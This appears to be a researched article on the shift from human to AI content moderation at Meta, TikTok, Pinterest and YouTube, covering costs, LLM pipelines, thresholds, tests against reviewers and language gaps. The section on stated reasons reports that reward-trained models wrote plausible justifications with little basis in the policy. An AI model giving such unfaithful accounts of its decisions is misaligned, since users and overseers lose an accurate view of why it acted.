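Chris Yiu, then Meta's policy director for northern Europe, told a committee of MPs in February 2025 that Meta had loosened its rules the month before because "areas of debate were being suppressed too much on our platform". He cited feedback that Meta had received over the years. MPs read him examples from leaked guidance on what users could now post, including a statement that immigrants are filthy. Yiu accepted that some of the changes were hard for the affected communities to hear, but said there should be room for difficult conversations.

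Wanting freer expression is a reason to loosen a platform's rules, but not to replace its staff, because people could apply the looser rules as well as software could. Looser rules also mean less work, since reviewers no longer have to look for posts that the platform permits, and a company can welcome those savings while sincerely wanting freer expression.

In January 2025, Meta narrowed its automatic searches for violations to make fewer mistakes. By March 2026, it was presenting more advanced AI as a way to reduce mistakes further. The two positions are consistent if the newer models are much better than the old filters, so this reason too depends on Meta's tests.

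### Cost

Law ruled out cost as a motive by using the word "solely", and he told MPs that "we make no apology for deploying the best available resources". Meta's announcement does not mention savings either, and the company denied the *Financial Times*' report that its main motive was to help pay for AI.

By a rough estimate, each moderation decision costs about 10p in wages in the UK and 1p in Colombia. The UK estimate uses the £26,000 a year that TikTok's lowest-paid trust and safety workers earned, according to a union figure that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2024. The Colombian estimate uses a contract moderator's pay of £235 a month. Both assume that a moderator watches 1,200 videos a day for 225 days a year, making 270,000 decisions. The estimates leave out managers, offices, counselling and the outsourcing company's profit, and 1,200 videos a day may be an unusually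 high target.

Pinterest cut its labelling costs by more than nine-tenths when it switched to LLMs. The same reduction would bring the cost of a decision made in London down from 10p to under 1p. This estimate is rough, and long videos would probably cost more to check than the images Pinterest mainly handles. Still, it suggests that a company could save about as much by sending the work to Colombia as by giving it to an LLM.

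TikTok appears to have replaced some moderators with AI and others with workers abroad. Law named "third parties" among the sources of improvement. Sky News found advertisements for moderators in places such as Lisbon, and workers told it that agencies abroad were advertising their jobs. Better AI might explain why TikTok needs fewer moderators, but not why it would replace a moderator in London with one in Morocco. TikTok says it wants to concentrate its operations in fewer places, which may make them easier to run, but lower wages are the more obvious attraction. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union called AI "a fig leaf for greed" and said TikTok wanted to avoid employing a large staff itself.

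Some evidence supports TikTok. It told the committee in early 2025 that it was spending $2 billion on safety that year, and in April 2026 it confirmed that it had. Cutting 400 London jobs at £26,000 each would save about £10 million a year in wages, less than 1% of that budget. The unions point out that TikTok's revenue in the UK and Europe had grown by about 40%, so the company hardly needed the money. But prosperous companies cut costs too, and London was one of several offices where TikTok reduced its staff.

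The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the claim that Meta is cutting reviewers mainly to pay for AI. Meta's 15,000 reviewers would cost about £390 million (roughly $500 million) a year even at the London wage, which is far above what many contractors earn. Meta's annual revenue was $164 billion, according to figures Onwurah read out at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee hearing in 2025. Dismissing every reviewer would save about 0.3% of revenue in wages, before paying for the AI that replaced them. Meta can afford to keep its reviewers, but a manager with a savings target might still cut them, especially if the software also did better in tests.

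## How does an AI moderation system reach a decision?

Large platforms such as TikTok and Meta run each post through several automated checks. Software compares the post with known violations, classifiers score it, and an LLM may then read it alongside the written policy. Depending on the results, the platform removes the post, leaves it up or sends it to a human reviewer.

### One post, from upload to decision

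Suppose a woman finds racist graffiti on her front door. She films it, reads the slur aloud, says how angry she is and uploads the video. The platform bans hate speech but lets users quote a slur to condemn it, so her video is within the rules.

TikTok checks uploads before other users can see them, according to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). It looks for matches with known material, using lists of hashes from bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery, and a bank of audio clips from earlier violations. A newly filmed video should not match any of this material.

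Near-copies make matching harder. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of an image with a false headline about public health. A screenshot of that image has the same false headline, but also shows a computer's menu bar along the top. A third image looks almost the same, but two changed words make its headline true. The software has to match loosely to catch the screenshot, but then it also removes the image with the accurate headline.

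The woman's video then goes to the classifiers. TikTok has separate models for images, audio, text and account behaviour, and the slur could give the video a high score for hate speech. At Meta, the model only produces the score and a separate enforcement system acts on it, so the company can change what happens at a given score without retraining the model.

Running an LLM on every upload would cost too much, so a cheaper model can first screen out posts that look harmless from further review. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which TikTok tested on live traffic for 12 types of violation. The filter compares each new video with a bank of "seed videos" that represent high-risk material. It screened out 97.5% of the traffic and passed the rest to a larger model that can process both pictures and text. The system used only 1.5% of the computing needed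 to run the larger model on everything. However, the larger model cannot catch violations that the filter screens out.

The woman's video resembles hateful material, so the filter passes it on. The LLM then receives a prompt, which is text containing its instructions. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version tested at Meta, in which the prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the post. The template also has space for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model works through the policy step by step and finishes with a true-or-false answer. For the graffiti video, one step might be to determine whether the speaker uses the slur to attack someone or to condemn it.

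The platform still needs a score, because a bare answer doesn't show how close the case was. TikTok's researchers trained their model to reply with a single word, yes or no. Before it produces a word, an LLM gives every possible word a number, and a higher number makes the word more likely. The software takes the numbers for "yes" (*Y*) and "no" (*N*) and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

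score = e^Y ÷ (e^Y + e^N)

If *Y* is 2 and *N* is 0, the score is about 0.88. If the two numbers are equal, it is 0.5.

TikTok removes a post automatically when its systems rate it as very likely to break the rules, mainly in clear-cut areas such as nudity. It sends doubtful cases to moderators, and the graffiti video would probably be one of them. Meta said in 2024 that it orders its human review queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. TikTok may send a video to moderators again once it has many views, so a decision to leave a post up isn't always final.

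An LLM can also help the person who makes the decision. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a research survey, describes systems that point a reviewer to the relevant policy clause. TikTok can use a model to pull the factual claims out of a video, so its misinformation specialists can check them without searching the whole recording.

### Giving a model the written policy

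Adding a new rule to an older classifier took a long time. Policy writers turned the rule into guidelines, people labelled thousands of posts to match them, and engineers trained a model on the labels. When the rule changed, the old labels no longer fitted it, and relabelling all the posts was often impractical. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, describes the newer method, in which the platform puts the policy itself into a language model's prompt and staff change a rule by editing the text.

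Companies still train these models on labelled examples. The off-the-shelf model that TikTok's researchers started with did worse than a conventional classifier. It overtook the classifier only after they trained it further, partly on videos that people labelled. Liu and colleagues argue that prompting alone works poorly for long policies with many exceptions and levels of severity.

A clearer definition does not always change a system's decision. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general-purpose LLMs and four systems built for moderation on three slurs that members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. Only the systems that took their policy from the prompt could be steered, and even in those, adding explicit definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions.

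A model's stated reasons can also be unreliable. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and became nearly empty. Some models wrote plausible justifications that had little basis in the policy. The researchers reduced the problem by also rewarding sound reasoning, as judged by another LLM or human reviewers. A platform that shows users an LLM's explanation for a removal may therefore be giving them a reason that had little to do with the decision.

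### Testing a model against expert reviewers

To test a model, a company needs posts that already have trustworthy labels, and these accumulate slowly. In the process Liu and colleagues describe, policy writers label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend about two months training expert reviewers. The experts produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which go through several rounds of correction.

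Engineers use some labelled posts to train the model and should set others aside to test it, since a model can do well on examples it has already learned. Before launch, Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. But the model only has to beat the company's current methods, which include older software and ordinary reviewers, so it could pass and still do worse than the most experienced reviewers.

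Pinterest has published a more detailed procedure for the LLM that labels its prevalence samples. That model removes no posts, but the same checks would suit a model that does. Dobi and colleagues first test it on a "gold set" of posts labelled by policy specialists, and compare its results with the majority vote of three human labels. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample. The team also refreshes the gold set and repeats the test, in case the policy, the posts or the model has changed.

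Some Meta employees have complained that the company has too few measures of how well its LLMs perform, according to heise online. Meta rejects the criticism.

Using a second LLM to check the first would be cheaper than using people, but the two may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies built them. As a result, a model used as a judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself. The questions tested general knowledge, so the figures may differ for moderation, but the results are a good reason to keep some human labels in every test.

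Replacing reviewers could make human-labeled examples scarcer. Meta and TikTok both train their software on reviewers' decisions, and each case that an LLM takes over means one fewer human decision to train on. Newer training methods need fewer examples, but they still need some. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, often needed only a few hundred examples to match one trained conventionally on tens of thousands. A platform could therefore manage with far fewer labels if experts made them and kept them up to date.

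### Where to set the threshold

The threshold is the score at which the platform acts. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. A system correctly removes 80% of the violations, or 8,000 posts, and wrongly removes 1% of the 990,000 permitted posts, or 9,900. Its precision is 8,000 out of 17,900, or about 45%, so more than half of the posts it removes should have stayed up.

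A 1% error rate lowers precision this much because permitted posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of permitted posts and still caught 80% of violations, it would make 990 wrong removals, and precision would rise to about 89%.

The platform usually can't get that improvement just by moving the threshold. With a higher threshold, the system acts on fewer permitted posts, but it also misses violations whose scores fall below the threshold. The table shows how one model might behave at three settings. The middle row is the system above, and the other two use invented but plausible rates.

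| Threshold | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Violations missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 29,700 | 1,000 | 23% | 90% |
| Middle | 8,000 | 9,900 | 2,000 | 45% | 80% |
| High | 6,000 | 990 | 4,000 | 86% | 60% |

Going from the middle threshold to the high one prevents 8,910 wrong removals but leaves 2,000 more violations up. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the rule. A platform might accept many wrong removals to catch threats against children, but very few to catch political insults.

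Human reviewers let a platform avoid part of this trade-off. Suppose the platform automatically removes posts that score above the high threshold and sends those between the middle and high thresholds to reviewers. The reviewers' queue holds 10,910 posts, of which 2,000 break the rules and 8,910 do not. If the reviewers judged every post correctly, the platform would make 8,000 correct removals and 990 wrong ones in total, the same result as with the better model.

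Reviewers make mistakes too. If they misjudged 10% of the queue, the totals would be 7,800 correct removals and 1,881 wrong ones, for a precision of about 81%. An LLM that reviewed the queue with the same 10% error rate would do equally well. A fair comparison would use only posts from the queue, because most posts overall are easy cases that nobody needed to review.

Precision is harder to achieve when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and a system wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags will be wrong. In the example above, where violations were ten times as common, wrongly flagging the same share of non-violating content gave 89% precision.

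LLMs can also make the threshold difficult to adjust. Liu and colleagues found that when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, its scores bunch near 0 and 1. The reasoning already contains the conclusion, so even a doubtful case can get an extreme score. Few posts then get the middle scores that a platform would want to send to human reviewers.

The researchers got more useful scores by running the model several times on the same post and averaging the results. They also had it answer, check specific points such as whether the post contained a link, and then answer again. In one task, with the threshold set so that 90% of flags were correct, the model caught 5% of violations without these checks and 59% with them.

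A company can loosen enforcement by raising a threshold, without changing its written rules or staff. When Meta relaxed its rules in January 2025, Zuckerberg also said its filters would need much higher confidence before removing content, according to Kayyali.

### Small changes in wording or model

An LLM's moderation decisions can change when someone edits only the punctuation in its policy, which human moderators would hardly notice. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, several versions of the same policy and had it sort requests for music playlists into categories such as hate and self-harm. The model's average accuracy was almost identical with a version that had different punctuation (78.90%) and one that had more concise wording (78.97%), but it classified some of the same requests differently. A company that checked only the average would miss that some users would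 get a different decision on the same post.

Policies laid out in bullet points and sections gave the best results, and wordy ones gave the worst. Palla and colleagues worry that companies will start to favor rules a model handles well over rules that depend on context.

Replacing the model, as Meta did when it switched from Gemini to Muse Spark, can shift decisions even if the policy stays the same. Dobi and colleagues found that recall differed by ten percentage points or more between individual models, so they require a new gold-set test at every update. They also use a fixed version of a model where they can, since providers may otherwise update it.

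Palla and colleagues recommend logging every edit to a prompt and the reason for it, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether a bad decision came from the policy's wording or from how the model interpreted it. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system that compares a new post with stored cases and decides by a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough, rather than having an LLM make the final decision. Staff change the policy by relabelling the cases, so a reworded sentence can't alter the result by accident.

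### Context outside the post

The facts that decide a case are often missing from the post. Whether a slur is an insult or a friendly greeting can depend on who is speaking to whom. Software can look up some of the missing context, as Meta's template does with the account's biography and recent posts, but it can't look up a private joke or an event nobody has written about yet.

TikTok's systems flagged a video by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact for "violent and criminal behaviour", although the charity had made it to reduce harm and encourage critical thinking. TikTok rejected the appeal, according to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*. TikTok says that moderators decide appeals, so a person may well have repeated the software's mistake. People also miss context, especially if they have to judge a video every few seconds.

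Models that learn from past examples have particular difficulty with new situations. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI "can only look backward" and that moderation therefore needs people. Some users also change their wording or images to avoid detection. Modern models recognise many altered copies that keyword lists would miss, but TikTok still has staff who investigate new kinds of harmful content and update what the software looks for.

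### One mistake, repeated and reversed

If a thousand reviewers judge similar posts, some will make mistakes, but not all the same ones. Reviewers who work from the same bad instructions may share an error, though their tiredness and personal judgement still vary. A single model repeats the same error on every similar post. If it misapplied the exception for quoting a slur, it could remove the graffiti video and thousands of others like it.

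Asking the same model again helps little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model, answering forecasting questions, were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Moderation is a different task, but appeals could have a similar problem if they go back to the model that removed the post.

Even without an LLM, an automated moderation system can repeat one error across many posts. Meta wrongly added a cartoon from Colombia to a bank of forbidden images. The cartoon imitated the national police crest and showed officers beating a man. Meta's matching software then removed copies across the platform, including one that a user had posted 16 months earlier. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 times, according to the Oversight Board. Each successful appeal restored one post, but Meta left the cartoon in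 the bank until the Board took up the case.

Meta could then reverse all the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts. A thousand separate human errors would have been much harder to find and undo. The blogging platform Tumblr also corrected a fault centrally in March 2026, after its automated system wrongly flagged several users, some of them transgender. Its parent company, Automattic, said it had switched off the system and restored those users' accounts, according to *Tumblr automated account bans march 2026* (2026).

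Central correction works only if someone notices the pattern of errors. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta check whether an image belongs in the bank when appeals over it often succeed. The Board also found that Meta did not measure the banks' accuracy for each policy, and asked the company to publish error rates. Meta agreed to carry out part of the recommendation on appeals, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

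## Do AI systems make fewer mistakes than human reviewers in tests?

Whether AI systems make fewer mistakes depends largely on which reviewers they are compared with. In tests at Pinterest, the best LLMs made about as many mistakes as a single outsourced reviewer, but usually made more mistakes than three such reviewers voting together. Meta reports that its systems outperform its reviewers, but it has not published error rates for either. LLMs still cannot catch most hate speech violations without also flagging many permitted posts, and they do worse in languages with little training data.

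### Meta's claims

In early tests that Meta announced in March 2026, one AI system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. Another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details, none of which any review team had caught. Meta also said AI had cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%, and views of adverts with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

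Of these results, only the one on solicitation directly compares AI with people, and Meta gives the improvement without either error rate. A 60% reduction could mean that reviewers got 10% of removals wrong and the AI got 4% wrong, or that reviewers got 40% wrong and the AI 16%. Meta also doesn't say whether it counts mistakes as a share of removals or of all the posts in the test.

The scam figure is hard to interpret because Meta has not said how many attempts the system missed or how many legitimate messages it blocked. Human reviewers mostly see what software or users send them, so they may never have seen these 5,000 attempts. The result suggests that AI can search places where people weren't looking, which is valuable, but it doesn't show whether AI judges messages more accurately than reviewers do.

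Meta's later figures are more modest. In its internal tests, LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations, heise online reported in June 2026. In November Meta gave the same two numbers as results from its "latest tests", according to Harrison Dupré. If reviewers got 10% of removals wrong, 13% fewer mistakes would bring that down to 8.7%. The 13% average is far below the 60% for solicitation, so the AI presumably gained much less in other areas, and it may have done worse than people in some.

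Meta hasn't published sample sizes or results by language for any of these tests, and it doesn't say whether the "humans" in its average were contractors or its most experienced staff. Its employees told the *Guardian* that the AI struggles with nuance, particularly outside English.

### Pinterest's tests against contracted reviewers

Pinterest scored LLMs and ordinary reviewers against its gold sets, which are posts that its policy specialists had labelled. The baseline was a single review by someone with training but no specialist expertise. Pinterest keeps the scores confidential and publishes only the differences from that baseline, in percentage points.

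In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on adult content. Most of them caught more violations than the human reviewer but also wrongly flagged many more permitted posts. With a prompt meant to balance the two kinds of error, GPT-5's share of violations caught was 13.5 percentage points higher than the reviewer's, and its share of permitted posts wrongly flagged was 16.5 points higher. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the differences were 22.5 and 47.7 points. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 5 of every 100 permitted posts, Gemini would have flagged about 53.

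The prompt affected the results as much as the choice of model did. When Tian and colleagues used a prompt designed to minimise wrongful flags, GPT-5 flagged slightly fewer permitted posts than the reviewer, but its recall fell to 10.3 points below the reviewer's. The team concludes that the LLMs performed as well as a single non-expert but worse than specialists.

Dobi and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models in two policy areas that Pinterest does not name. This time they compared the models with one reviewer from an outsourcing company. In the table, a plus sign is better for violations caught, and a minus sign is better for permitted posts wrongly flagged.

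| Difference from one reviewer, in percentage points | Area A: violations caught | Area A: permitted posts wrongly flagged | Area B: violations caught | Area B: permitted posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Three LLM answers, majority vote | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
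| Three reviewers, majority vote | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |

Only the three reviewers voting together both missed less and made fewer wrongful flags than the single reviewer. GPT-5.4 was more cautious than the single reviewer and missed more. Gemini caught more than the single reviewer but also made more wrongful flags. In area B, Claude Opus 4.6 missed more and made more wrongful flags than the single reviewer.

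Gemini came close to the human panel in area B by another measure, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A system needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1 score. In area B, Gemini scored 2.4 points above the single reviewer, and the human panel scored 2.7 above. In area A, Gemini scored only 0.2 points above the single reviewer, and the panel 3.4 above.

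The results suggest that LLMs are improving. In area A, GPT-5 with an early prompt caught 8.4 points fewer violations than the reviewer and wrongly flagged 4.5 points more of the permitted posts. GPT-5.4, given the complete policy, caught 2 points more violations and wrongly flagged 2.3 points more of the permitted posts. Both the model and the prompt changed, so some of the improvement may be due to the prompt.

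Pinterest's method may overstate the LLMs' accuracy. Its engineers edit a prompt, test it on the specialists' posts and edit it again, so the final prompt may work better on those posts than on new ones. Violations also made up about half of the adult-content test set, so precision would be much lower on the platform, where violations are rare.

### A comparison with professional video reviewers

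People did much better than AI in a test by employees of Zefr, a company that helps keep adverts away from unsuitable videos. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, in about a dozen languages. People and six AI models had to identify videos about drugs, alcohol or tobacco, videos about death, injury or war, and videos for children. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, dated from 2024 and early 2025.

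The best models had an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.98 for the professional reviewers. Almost all of the gap came from videos the models wrongly flagged. Based on the published rates, Gemini 2.0 Flash missed about 20 of the 823 videos that belonged in a risk category, while the reviewers missed about 25. But Gemini wrongly flagged about 150 of the other 677 videos, roughly ten times as many as the reviewers did.

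GPT-4o made the opposite mistake on videos about death, injury and war, finding only 64% of them, while people found 96%. Some errors came from a single misleading word. Every model put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the drugs category, and two models did the same with a video called "grass dealer", which was about lawn care. People also made mistakes. One reviewer didn't count a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, as violent, but all the models did.

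Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which shared the top score, cost $28 for the whole set, or about 2 cents a video, while the human reviewers cost $974, or about 65 cents a video.

The test's design favoured the human reviewers because their own decisions served as the answer key. Their score comes from a senior colleague's check of a sample of those decisions. Any reviewer mistake outside the sample stayed in the key and counted against a model that got the video right. The true gap was therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest, although such mistakes are unlikely to explain all of Gemini's 150 or so wrongful flags.

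### Who decides what is correct?

In each of these tests, a decision counts as correct if it agrees with a label that somebody chose. Experts do not always choose the same one. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers separately judged posts from the social network Bluesky as safe or unsafe, and a third settled their disagreements. The paper reports their agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.813. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

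kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each flagged 10% of posts at random, they would agree on 82% of posts, because both would flag 1% and both would pass 81%. If they instead agree on 94%, kappa is 0.12 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.67. For a kappa of 0.813, they would have to agree on almost 97%. They would still disagree on about 3% of posts, which is about a third as many as either of them flags. An advantage as small as Meta's 13% could disappear if a different expert decided the correct answers.

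Agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is right, either. Tian and colleagues point out that reviewers who agree with each other but not with the specialists are probably misreading the policy in the same way. Labels can also change when a company retrains the people who write them, as happened with Meta's estimates of nudity on Instagram.

Test results depend as much on which human reviewers the AI is compared with as on the answer key. At Pinterest, using panels of three reviewers instead of one raised the F1 score by about 3 points, so a single review is a fairly weak baseline. Moderators are also easier to outperform when they have little time to think. One in London said TikTok had expected her to watch 1,200 videos a day. A platform that sets such targets can truthfully say that AI makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers, even though lower targets might have reduced mistakes just as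 much.

Some tests treat past moderation decisions as the correct answers. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes an earlier test based on the rules of 95 Reddit communities. For each community, the researchers took 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that were still up, and they found that commercial LLMs performed comparably to the moderators. But a rule-breaking comment may stay up because no moderator saw it, and an LLM that flagged it would be marked wrong.

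AI systems and human reviewers may also handle cases of different difficulty. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), outside researchers agreed with 90.3% of Bluesky's automated labels but only 75.5% of its manual ones. This does not mean the software would do better on the same cases, because it mostly labelled visual material such as nudity, while the manual labels covered matters such as threats, which depend more on wording and context.

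### Hate speech

AI does worst in tests on hate speech, and the largest of these tests used ordinary posts. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had three native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from one day in September 2022. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful under Twitter's rules at the time.

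The researchers then tried several classifiers and chose the best one for each language. These included Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for abuse. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a much newer LLM, caught a large share of the hate speech only by also flagging a large number of harmless tweets.

Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were rude but did not attack a protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets that the classifiers scored as most hateful. The classifiers also mistook quoting a slur for using one, the same mistake that could get the woman's video removed in the graffiti example.

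Platforms' own systems may do better, because Meta and TikTok train their models on many labelled examples, whereas the researchers gave GPT-5.1 none. The researchers did not score human moderators, because they used human annotators' labels as the correct answers. Tonneau and colleagues note that their annotators agreed only moderately about where hate speech begins, so a moderator working alone would also have made many mistakes by this standard.

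Ready-made moderation services have similar problems. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five services, two from Google and one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. All five tended to miss hate speech that used stereotypes or coded language instead of slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged replies that challenged hate speech, slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. This was partly because the services often treated a group's name, such as "black", as a sign of hate. At least two of the services used models from 2023, and the audit did not compare the services with human reviewers.

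Whether a post is removed can depend on which model reviews it. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, on identical content about 125 groups and found that their verdicts were inconsistent. Some of the test sentences used a slur but praised the people it referred to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation service from the French company Mistral treated the slur as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the praise, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where the researchers work. Neither approach is plainly wrong, since some platforms ban slurs outright and others allow them in some contexts. The researchers are now comparing the systems' verdicts with people's.

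Small models can flag too little or too much. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini, a cheaper version of one of the models Pinterest tested, missed nearly a fifth of harmful content. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model from Meta, flagged almost everything. A platform that uses a small model to save money cannot assume it will perform like the same company's large model.

### Languages and dialects

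AI moderation generally works best in languages with plenty of training data. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a moderation system for Singapore, and its developers tried several encoders, which turn text into numbers that a classifier can use. With the best encoder, from OpenAI, the system had an F1 score of 0.88 in both Chinese and Singlish, the local variety of English, but 0.78 in Malay and 0.67 in Tamil. With an encoder from Cohere, it scored 0.66 in Chinese and 0.04 in Tamil, which made it practically useless for Tamil speakers.

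*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) also cites evidence that LLMs do substantially worse in Bangla, Turkish and Marathi than in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a project in which native speakers who knew the local culture labelled hate speech and abuse in fifteen African languages. The models' performance depended heavily on the language.

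People who mix languages get even less attention from researchers. Many speakers, for example, switch between Hindi and English in one sentence or write one language in the script of another. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that most safety tests contain no mixed text. A company could therefore test its system in Hindi and English and still not know how it handles the way many Indians write.

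More training data does not always solve the problem. Tonneau and colleagues found that detection was particularly poor in the non-European languages they tested, but also that it was worse in English than in several other European languages.

LLMs can also judge the same post differently depending on who seems to have written it. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to text and asked LLMs whether it was hateful. Some verdicts flipped, more often for some ethnic groups than others. Larger models were more consistent.

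These results weaken Meta's claim to cover almost everyone online, because a system can accept posts in a language and still misjudge them. But in a language with only one or two reviewers, even a mediocre model might be an improvement. Meta would have to compare its AI with its current reviewers in each language to find out.

### AI and people working together

AI and people tend to make different mistakes, so a platform may do better using both. In the Zefr test, Gemini 2.0 Flash missed few risky videos but flagged too many safe ones. If reviewers had checked only the videos it flagged, they could have watched about 960 videos instead of 1,500 and corrected most of the wrongful flags. They would have saved more time on a real platform, where a much smaller share of videos is risky.

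Handing posts to human reviewers works only if the AI passes on the right ones. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trained a second model to predict from an LLM's output whether its decision is reliable enough to use or the post should go to a person. It reports that this method chose cases for human review better than existing measures of an LLM's uncertainty. The method also accounts for the different amounts of harm done by different mistakes, such as missing a threat or wrongly removing a joke.

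Tonneau and colleagues simulated a similar arrangement for hate speech. Their classifiers were poor at deciding which tweets were hateful but good at ranking them, and the top-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained about half of all the hateful ones. For a million tweets, reviewers would have a queue of 32,000, of which roughly 1,450 would be hateful. They would read about 22 tweets for each hateful one they found, compared with about 345 if they picked tweets at random.

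In the simulation, moderators started with tweets that had high hate scores and were already getting attention ten minutes after posting. The number of moderators the platform had reported would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech, on average across six languages. They would have reduced exposure noticeably in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. About 1,000 moderators would have been enough to prevent most of the exposure in German, while Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many.

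The researchers estimated that preventing 80% of exposure to English-language hate speech would have cost Twitter about 1.3% of its annual revenue, with moderators earning $20 an hour, and that doing so in all eight languages would have cost 7.9%. They assumed a slower and more expensive review process than platforms probably use, so the real cost could be lower. By these estimates, the AI available to Twitter was already good enough to prevent most exposure to hate speech if the company hired enough people to check what it found.

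## How have error rates changed on the platforms themselves?

Meta makes fewer wrongful removals than it did in 2024, but much of the improvement came in 2025, when the company removed less content and was still testing its newer AI. By June 2026, LLMs had taken over about half of its human review requests. Over that period, the accuracy of removals rose on Instagram and barely changed on Facebook. The closest thing to an experiment with fewer reviewers took place in 2020, when the pandemic sent moderators home and platforms had to rely on their software.

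### The pandemic in 2020

Platforms that replace reviewers today usually do so after improving their software or changing their rules, and either could alter the error rate. In March 2020, reviewers left because of the COVID-19 pandemic, whether or not the software was ready.

YouTube's software normally flagged possible violations for human reviewers, who cleared millions of harmless videos every quarter. Without most of those reviewers, YouTube could either remove only what the rest had time to check or let the software remove many more videos unchecked. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company let the software remove more and accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety. The table combines YouTube's figures with those in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes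 Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | about 40,000 | 161,000 |

Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. The simplest explanation is that the share of removals that were wrong also roughly doubled. However, YouTube had also stopped giving strikes (penalties that count against an account) for most videos removed without human review. This gave users with weak cases less reason to appeal, which could have raised the success rate by itself.

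The number of wrongful removals is unknown, but it was at least 161,000. If half of all removals had been wrong, as among those appealed, the total would have been 5.7 million. That is surely too high, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case.

Removing more videos automatically also had benefits. Of the videos YouTube removed that quarter, 42% had never been viewed, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Still, YouTube brought human moderators back later that year. According to YouGov, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that computers lacked people's grasp of cultural context and nuance.

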